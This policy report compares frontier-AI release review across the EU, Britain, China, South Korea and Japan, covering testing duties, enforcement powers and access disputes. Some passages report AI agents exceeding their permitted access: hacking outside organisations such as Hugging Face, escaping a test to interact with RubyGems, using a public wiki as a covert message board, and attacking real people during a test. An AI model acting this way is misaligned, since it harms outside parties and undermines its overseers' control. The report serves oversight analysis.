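The company explains its decision in a Safety and Security Model Report. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable, describe the conditions under which they would no longer be, and include all evaluation results relevant to understanding them. For each relevant evaluation, it provides at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Reviewers can use these to spot a broken test or a model that kept refusing, which might not show up in a table of scores. The report also includes any available reports from outside testers, who still decide whether to publish their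 findings.

The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, so the office may first see it on launch day. The company can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it must then supply an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and any important changes to the wider risk landscape. Customers could be using Heron for three weeks before the AI Office saw the full test results. A deadline two weeks before release, like the one for the framework, would let officials raise concerns while the company could still easily fix the model.

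The AI Office may already know something about the model. The European Commission says it has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since 2025 to improve how they assess and reduce risks. These talks could influence a release, but they are private, so outsiders cannot tell how often they have done so.

Companies can redact the report only where national security laws that apply to them require it. This could matter for American developers, because the NSA's hacking benchmark is classified and they might not be allowed to share their results on it. The public gets at most a summary, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

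### Security, updates and incidents

The company must also protect Heron's weights from theft, starting before release and continuing until it deletes or publishes them. The Code calls for defences against insiders and against outside attackers as capable as a team of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A foreign intelligence service could spend far more, so a company that expects one to attack needs stronger defences. Models less capable than an existing open-weight model are exempt, since thieves would gain little from stealing them.

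The Code is relatively strong on updates. If a deliberate change materially undermines the company's case for the model's safety, the company must repeat the full assessment and update the report before customers get the new version. A checkpoint that can take over a network its predecessor could not, as happened with Mythos Preview, should therefore trigger a new review even if the product name stays the same. New tools or a larger computing budget can also trigger one. The company must also update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is due in less than a month, or the model qualifies as similarly safe.

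After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. This access lets more people look for problems that the original testers missed. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

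When a model is involved in a serious incident, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm and runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement. The company has two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment. The five-day rule expressly includes cyberattacks, so it fits an attack like the one on Hugging Face much better than California's definition does.

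### Who has signed the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the part most relevant to security review. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the rules would hold back innovation and that Europe had taken "the wrong path" (Euronews, 2025). No Chinese company was among the first to sign, according to TechInformed, and the Commission's list still does not include Z.ai, whose open-weight models the US government has assessed.

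Meta and Z.ai must still comply with the Act if they offer a model with systemic risk in the Union. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, companies that follow neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. A company could, for example, submit its own framework and test results and argue that they meet all four duties. It would be less able to predict what the Commission would accept, but freer to argue that its own staff's tests are enough, since only the Code requires outside testers.

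Signing the Code does not guarantee that a company complies with the Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance with the general duties. Samwald and colleagues say that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In practice, signatories get clearer expectations and less paperwork.

Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems. According to the law firm WSGR, however, it did not delay the start of enforcement for general-purpose models.

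## How the EU enforces these duties and what they leave out

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order them off the EU market and fine the developers. By early December the only formal steps it had made public were information requests. Its powers are strong once a model is on sale in the EU, but much less certain while a developer is still testing the model, keeps it for its own staff or offers it only abroad, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April.

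### The four powers

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it can demand or impose |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests (Article 91) | To check whether a company complies | The documents the Act requires, and any other necessary information |
| Evaluations (Article 92) | If that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Access to the model, including source code |
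| Measures (Article 93) | Where "necessary and appropriate" | Compliance, safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Fines (Article 101) | If a company intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or refuses any of the above | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission would normally work down this list, although the Act doesn't require it to take every step. *Article 91* of the Act requires an information request to state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for their answers.

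The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model or have independent experts do it. Under procedural rules adopted in July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), testers can ask for the model's weights, the computers that run it and everything the developer's own employees can use. The developer may also have to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing, which would make it harder for the developer to train its next model to pass their tests. When choosing outside experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. This requirement is sensible, but it could shrink an already small pool, because the most experienced testers tend to work with the developers regularly.

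Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to require safeguards if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. A company can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. Article 93's clause on ordering companies to meet their obligations lists Articles 53 and 54 but omits Article 55, which contains the testing duties. A company ordered to redo its hacking tests could therefore argue that the Commission must first evaluate the model itself. The Commission could still fine the company for breaching Article 55, because the fining power covers any relevant provision of the Act.

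Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine on any ground is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for companies that refuse information or access, but the amended text has no such tier. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

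The July rules also contain the EU's most direct means of stopping a launch. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a fining case. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that points to an infringement on first examination. This is close to an emergency veto, but officials would have to learn of the danger before the launch. A company could also challenge the power in court because Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures.

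The AI Omnibus, the law that amended the Act in July 2026, did not delay any of this. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission's annotated version of the amended Act shows no changes to the four articles on enforcement. The reform also extended the AI Office's supervision to AI systems whose maker built the underlying model, and to those that form part of the largest online platforms.

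### An office that prefers to talk

The European Commission says the AI Office regards its private technical dialogues with developers as "a first tool of choice" and may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. It says this approach did not change in August. Starting with dialogue makes sense because engineers can often settle questions much faster than lawyers, and because the office has few people to run formal cases.

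The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, The Next Web reported. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, an Associated Press report (McNeil, 2026), instead describes 38 additional people joining the AI Office to monitor companies. The two figures may count the same team differently. The whole office had more than 125 staff in April, but most do other work. Britain's AISI had more than 100 technical staff and could pay above standard government rates, whereas the AI Office had rigid pay scales and a hiring process that took months.

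Pour Demain, a think tank whose report Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, more than four times the reported 36. Five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can help, including by sending the office a formal alert that triggers an investigation. Outside advisers can't fully replace staff who know a developer's systems and can start testing as soon as a model arrives.

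### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies got requests about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

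Virkkunen said at the time that some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Dialogue no longer seems to be enough for OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The cases concern OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report in *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

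The Commission has also had trouble getting incident reports. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), it has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. In another case, OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said it had received a report on the incident from OpenAI but would not say when. The date matters because the Act requires such reports without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks.

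On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) judges a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable. No formal evaluation, order or fine under these articles is publicly known.

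That is a slow but not unusual start. When the EU began enforcing its Digital Services Act against large online platforms in 2023, the Commission opened cases against X, TikTok and others within months, but none of those cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that the cases still changed how platforms behaved. But platforms change less from month to month than frontier models do, so enforcement at the same pace would achieve less for frontier models.

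### Getting hold of Mythos

In April 2026, European authorities had little ability to examine Anthropic's Mythos Preview themselves. Of the eight national cybersecurity agencies whose officials spoke to Politico, only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic about the model, and it had not been able to test it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would not comment, and the Commission did not answer when asked whether the AI Office had access. Britain's AISI had already published its test results. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* attributes the difference mainly to Europe's lack of an institute with comparable technical skill, since Anthropic had signed the EU's Code of Practice and was not refusing to cooperate in general.

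In May, thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA to get access to Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that George Osborne, a former British chancellor who works for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission offering access to a new model that could find and exploit software flaws. By then, the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access to Mythos.

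Anthropic may not have been free to agree to EU access. Washington opposed wider access to the model on security grounds, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026). Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted in the article, offered another explanation. He said Anthropic wanted only the best testers and as few leaks as possible, and that AISI had a track record while the AI Office was "an unknown quantity". Both explanations are plausible, and neither has much to do with what EU law required.

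In early June Anthropic offered ENISA access. The talks then turned to how the agency could use the model securely, according to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Days later, before those arrangements were in place, the US export order shut down Mythos 5. Commerce then eased the order but required Anthropic to limit Mythos 5 to approved US organisations, so American officials presumably had to agree before an EU agency could get access.

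On 10 September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 alongside GPT-6 Astra. ENISA got access to Astra about a week after its release but waited five months for a Mythos model, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA had, so the tests may not show the model's full capabilities.

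The prospect of a formal demand under Article 92 of the AI Act probably strengthened the EU's position in the final talks over Mythos. Regnier had said in May that the Commission would use its new powers to get the model if necessary, and access came less than six weeks after those powers took effect. But the Commission has not said that it made such a demand, and Anthropic had offered access in June, before the Commission could have made one. The case does not show what happens when a company refuses.

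### Models that are not on the EU market

The Act is structured like a product law. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that it does not cover models still being tested, because it excludes research, development and prototyping.

The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. The Act partly supports this reading. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use, and developers must notify the Commission once they know that a model will cross the computing threshold, which they usually know before release. These provisions would have little effect if the Act applied to a model only from its release.

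Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. The Commission had promised to explain how the duties apply during development, but its 2025 guidelines contain no significant explanation, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

The most defensible reading seems to be a middle one, in which a company that intends to sell a model in the EU has to manage its risks from the start of training, and the Commission can ask afterwards how it did so. On this reading, a model that is never offered in the EU remains largely outside the Act, even if it causes harm there. The Hugging Face investigation could test this, because one of the models involved was Sol, which OpenAI released publicly that month. The research exclusion is a much weaker defence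 for a commercial product than for an experiment that OpenAI never meant to sell.

Virkkunen's officials are already acting on the broader reading. By October, their questions about security included whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of. That is partly a question about testing, so if a company refused to answer by arguing that the Act does not cover research, the courts might have to decide.

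### Internal use

The European Commission interprets "placing on the market" to include a company's use of a model in internal processes if those processes are essential for providing a product or service to others, or if they affect people's rights in the EU. For example, an insurer that used its own frontier model to decide claims from customers in Spain would qualify.

AI developers' internal use of their own models is harder to classify. Suppose a Californian company keeps its strongest model private and has it write the code for a chatbot that Europeans use. The Commission could call the model essential to the service if the company could no longer maintain the chatbot without it. The company could reply that the model is a tool like any other and that customers never interact with it. The guidelines aren't legally binding, so a court might accept either argument.

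Mythos Preview spent six weeks in internal use before Anthropic announced it. Companies that signed the Code have promised to do some testing during internal use, whether or not the Act covers that stage, but companies that did not sign could argue that they don't have to do any. OpenAI's report on the Austrian wiki suggests that the company either accepts that agents working internally can trigger the Act's reporting duty or does not think the point is worth disputing.

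### Limited release abroad

Mythos Preview went mainly to American companies. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not released the model on the European market. If Anthropic had given it to even one bank in Frankfurt, the full duties would probably have applied. Anthropic did not name around 40 of the organisations with access, so outsiders could not easily check whether any were in the EU.

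In April the Commission said only that it was examining the implications under EU law. In May Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, told the European Parliament that to operate in the EU, Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction in August. She hoped it would honour the Code "if and when" it released Mythos to the general public, so she seemed to accept that the most important duties were not yet due.

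This is the clearest gap in the Act. It discourages developers from sharing a dangerous model with European defenders, because doing so brings duties they can otherwise avoid. Yet a thief who steals the model from an American partner, or an agent that escapes from that partner's systems, can attack European hospitals just as easily.

For Mythos the gap may have lasted only about two months, but that was when officials most needed to know what the new model could do. In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5. If Fable 5 is on the EU market, the Commission can evaluate the underlying model. Its procedural rules also let it ask for the same access Anthropic's employees have, including to a version with fewer safeguards.

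### National security

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and it leaves national security to the member states. The word "exclusively" keeps this exclusion narrow. Mythos Preview went to banks and software companies, so its hacking ability alone would not have exempted it.

The Act is less clear about a model built solely for an intelligence agency. The exclusion refers to AI systems, meaning finished applications, while the testing duties apply to the models inside them. A company could reasonably argue that the exclusion also covers a model with no other use, but that argument would fail if the company later sold the model to ordinary customers.

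Another government's security policy could be a bigger obstacle. Article 92 contains no exception for a company whose home government forbids it to share a model. If the US government again required a licence for foreign access to a model, and the AI Office demanded access, the developer could face an EU fine for obeying US law. It could argue that it had not refused intentionally or negligently, but the Commission has not said whether it would accept that argument.

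The AI Office also has no intelligence service of its own, because national security is the member states' responsibility. This makes some tests of models' hacking and weapons capabilities harder for it than for AISI, which works with Britain's security agencies.

### Reports that arrive at release

Companies that follow the Code need not submit the full risk report until launch day, but the Act allows the Commission to ask questions earlier. Under Article 91, it can request any information necessary to assess compliance, and the article does not expressly require the model to be on sale. A company could still use the scope argument and say that an unreleased model is not yet covered. The Commission responds that it already receives information through notifications and dialogue.

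GPT-6 Astra was a good opportunity to test this. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that the unreleased model might have reached OpenAI's highest level of hacking risk. The Commission had gained its powers five days earlier, and the launch was almost four weeks away. The Commission has not said whether it asked to test the model before the launch. ENISA got access within about a week of release, faster than with Mythos, but customers already had the model by then.

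A formal case that starts at release can easily take longer than the model stays current. Suppose the AI Office gives a company two weeks to answer an information request, gets access to the model two weeks later, and then tests it for the 20 business days that the Code recommends to developers. It could order safeguards after about eight weeks. A fine would take at least three more weeks because the company has a right to respond, which brings the total to at least 77 days. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. The two-week periods are made up for this example, and real cases would probably take longer.

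### No fixed consequence for a bad result

The Act does not oblige the Commission to take action on any test result, even if ENISA found that Mythos 5 could take over a power grid. The Commission may require safeguards if an evaluation raises serious concern, but it may also decide that talking to the provider is enough. It has published no threshold for restricting or withdrawing a model, and Regnier spoke only of "extreme cases".

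This flexibility has some merit, because tests go out of date within months and a score that is alarming for a model anyone can use may be tolerable for one that only vetted defenders can use. Companies also have better protection than Anthropic had in June, because fines require a hearing and judges can review them. But the flexibility makes each decision political. The US government treats European technology rules as a trade issue, and without a published threshold the Commission would have to explain why it had singled out an American model.

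Even a firm decision may come too late. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can respond to an order by saying it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He would like regulators to specify what they might require, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has dealt with the safety problem. The Commission could do this through binding commitments on how a company runs its tests, which would carry over to the next model.

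Withdrawal from the market is least effective for open-weight models. Italy banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's app in January 2025, but anyone could still download the weights, as CEPS points out. CEPS suggests placing duties on the platforms that distribute model weights, including GitHub and Hugging Face. That could slow the spread of a dangerous model, though copies would still circulate on file-sharing networks and sites outside the EU.

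## Review in Britain, China, South Korea and Japan

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has some of the world's most experienced government testers but no legal right to access a model. China can block an AI service from launching, but its required tests mainly cover the content of answers. South Korea's law sets a computing threshold and very small fines, while Japan relies on cooperation.

| Question | Britain | China | South Korea | Japan |
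|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Those that developers agree to share | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China | Those trained with at least 10^26 operations that meet further criteria | No defined class |
| Hazards | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, weak safeguards | Mainly illegal or politically unacceptable content | Safety risks that the developer identifies | Whatever the developer takes from official guidelines |
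| Stage | Often shortly before release | Before public launch | Throughout the model's life | Not fixed |
| Tester | AISI | The company or an assessor it hires, then officials | The company | The company |
| Bad result | Private advice, sometimes publication | No filing, so no lawful public launch | A possible order to correct or suspend | Official guidance |

### Britain's access by consent

AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Its annual budget in 2025 was about £66 million, compared with CAISI's operating budget of $15 million. Bloomberg described AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, as cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

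Developers cooperate partly because they get useful work in return. In September 2025 OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI had given the testers details of how the safeguards worked and versions of its models with some protections removed. Anthropic said the same month that one jailbreak found by government testers had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw.

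AISI also publishes some of its results, so the public knows more about models' hacking ability from British tests than from the American government's. There is little sign so far that AISI softens its findings to keep developers happy, though it could be tempted to. Its reports on OpenAI's Astra models and on Claude Mythos 5's attack on real people were unflattering to both companies.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that attack, which happened during one of AISI's own tests, also led it to pause its highest-risk hacking evaluations until it had tightened controls on internet access, set up real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation work. No other organisation could easily have filled in during the pause, because few testers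 have comparable tools and access.

### America first

In September 2026 AISI also lost access to some American models. Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1, the first time the company had excluded the institute from testing one of its models before release, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic said only a set of US organisations could use the model. The Commerce Department's June conditions had already limited Mythos 5 in this way, so Anthropic may have had little choice about Mythos 5.1.

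Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 in June. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Stan writes that the Americans wanted to secure their own systems before partners got the models. A senior official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

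*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) names Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as the models AISI would reportedly not get to test. The companies had released them two days before the report.

| Model | Release | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, limited | Tested, with results published that month |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | By 9 September, limited | Not received before release |
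| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly withheld |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly withheld |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Pre-release version tested |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Pre-release version tested |

The American argument has some force. If a model can break into government networks, the country where it was built has good reason to want its own defences ready first. But preparing them requires a head start of days or weeks, whereas AISI missed the releases altogether. The lost access is also harder to assess because AISI had paused its most dangerous hacking tests for much of September, so it probably couldn't have run all of them on the new models. It lost more in biology and safeguards testing, where it had announced no such pause.

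The US government soon reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carries a Reuters summary of a Telegraph report, published on 11 October, that developers could again share models with AISI before release. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models after working with developers and the US government.

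AISI's December publications show that access had resumed for both companies. According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later. The 12 runs on AISI's hardest network took a median of 15.4 hours each. At that pace, running them one after another would have taken about 185 hours, so the testers must have run several at once to finish in four days. AISI published the results on 1 December, two weeks after the release.

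The episode lasted only a few weeks, but it showed that a third party's request can suddenly end Britain's access. Britain had no right it could invoke to keep that access, and neither company had broken a rule.

### A British law in pieces

Britain has discussed a frontier AI law for years without passing one. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in October 2026 ministers were still struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. The government has instead started adding to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and deals mainly with protecting essential services.

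On 12 October the government said it would consider using the bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks, including AI systems that evade human oversight. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also mentions reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Narayan told developers "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". This was advice, which suggests that the minister has no power to stop a release.

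The government proposed a much stronger clause around the same time. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. That could turn AISI's voluntary access into a legal right, depending on the final wording and on whom ministers choose to do the testing.

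A committee of MPs wants to go further. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's framework. Several concern release directly:

- officials have no statutory power to get access to a model
- developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before release
- nobody has a power to restrict or halt deployment
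- there are too few safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed, such as open weights.

The committee also wants controls on training and on internal use before release. It proposes a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside targeted rules for known risks. A general duty is useful when hazards change faster than legislation, but companies may not know what it requires until a regulator or court applies it. The government conventionally replies to such reports within two months, so its reply is due in January 2027.

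Even a strong law would have limited reach, as the committee acknowledges, because American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Britain could threaten to keep a model off its market, but a developer might accept that for a while, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos Preview mainly to American companies. If Britain had had a legal right of access in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic would also have faced a British demand that conflicted with an American request. The right would still have helped, because a company can more easily refuse an informal request from Washington when it has a legal duty to Britain than when it is giving AISI access voluntarily.

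On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants the group to agree that year on keeping AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

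### China's filing system

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have been in force since 15 August 2023. They require providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Regulators interpret this category broadly enough to include nearly any chatbot open to the public.

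A company that wants to launch a chatbot goes through roughly four steps:

1. It checks its training data, tests its model's answers and writes up the results, or hires an assessor to do so.
2. It submits the results to the regulator's provincial office, with test questions, lists of blocked keywords and access to the model.
3. Officials put their own questions to the model and may send the company back to fix problems.
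4. The national regulator completes the filing, and the service can open to the public.

China's "filing" process works much like a licence in practice. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou whose model had failed at the first attempt for reasons the company found unclear. The process took months. Regulators had completed filings for 302 services by the end of 2024, so the system slows launches but does not stop companies from releasing products.

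The measures do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. A developer can therefore sell a model to customers abroad without filing. It can also train a model and let its own staff use it before filing, so the measures largely do not cover the hazards of internal use.

### What the Chinese tests cover

The most detailed public account of the tests is a technical document, TC260-003, that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 largely follows it. The document lists 31 risks in five groups, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringement of people's rights. The pass marks are unusually exact:

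| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third test is sensible because it stops a developer from passing the second with a model that refuses almost everything. Chinese developers can at least find out what score they need, whereas Western safety frameworks rarely set such clear numbers.

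But these pass marks suit ordinary content better than rare catastrophic risks. A model could answer 15 of 300 forbidden questions and still pass, which may be tolerable if the answers are rude jokes but not if they explain how to make a nerve agent. The tests also measure only what a model writes in reply to a question, not what it can do on a cyber range. Some questions on terrorism or national security may touch on weapons or hacking, but the published requirements include no capability evaluation like AISI's.

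China addresses the hazards of frontier models mainly in voluntary documents. The standards committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, first published in September 2024 and revised a year later, discusses cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance, one of which was to test their models.

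The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks a developer should not accept, and it covers hacking, biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The laboratory tested a range of Chinese and foreign models against these lines and found that none had crossed a red one. Those models are now well over a year old, so the result is of little use for judging current ones. The framework still shows that Chinese researchers know how to run such tests and that China mainly lacks a requirement to run them.

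On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). These standards could cover training and internal use, which the filing system does not cover. It is too early to tell whether they will require tests for hacking or weapons capabilities.

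Chinese political language about AI risk has also become stronger. That month an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay has no legal force, but Chinese officials already review every public chatbot before launch. Adding these hazards to that review would be easier than building one from nothing, as Britain or the United States would have to do.

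### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the recall problem

The Chinese company Moonshot announced its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the model led all open-weight models on a progress index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Because of the hacking risk, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its new model's training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%, so the removal took away about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain the new model would otherwise have made.

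Removing training material makes particular sense for an open-weight model, because a user who downloads the weights can easily remove the safeguards but would find it harder to restore knowledge that the model never learned. The best evidence comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, some of them at AISI, filtered material related to biological threats out of the data before training models on it. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

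Hacking ability is probably harder to remove this way. A dangerous biological procedure depends on fairly specialised knowledge, but hacking seems to depend largely on general coding and reasoning skill, which Moonshot could not have filtered out without ruining the product. This would explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro still scores 81%.

In the 12 days between announcing the model and publishing its weights, Moonshot could still have responded to a bad test result by delaying publication, training the model further or offering it only through its own servers. AISI needed four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, so 12 days would have been enough for a prepared team with full access. After Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, testers could still study the model, but no one could change the copies already in circulation.

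None of the regimes clearly required an outside hacking test in those 12 days. China's filing rules apply to public services and set no separate capability test for publishing weights. The US programme reportedly excludes open models, and AISI depends on invitations. The EU's duties could apply if Moonshot offers the model in the Union and it counts as having systemic risk, but an EU order to withdraw the model would not delete copies already downloaded.

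After an open-weight model is released, a government can still ask hosting sites to take the files down, tell companies not to use the model, and use the model itself to look for flaws that attackers will soon find. These steps may slow attackers and help defenders somewhat, but they are much weaker than switching off a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within hours of the US order. Reviewers therefore have to finish reviewing an open-weight model before its release, and with a wider safety margin.

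### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it concerns promotion of the industry, labelling of AI-generated content and "high-impact" uses such as healthcare and lending. Article 32 deals with powerful models, and the Act's implementing decree sets a threshold of 10^26 training operations, the same as California's and ten times the EU's. For Article 32 to apply, a system must also meet criteria on how advanced it is and how much it could affect people's lives and safety.

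A developer above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The law doesn't prescribe hacking or weapons tests, or require outside testers or official approval before release. Foreign companies that serve Korean users must comply too, and those above a certain size must appoint a representative in South Korea.

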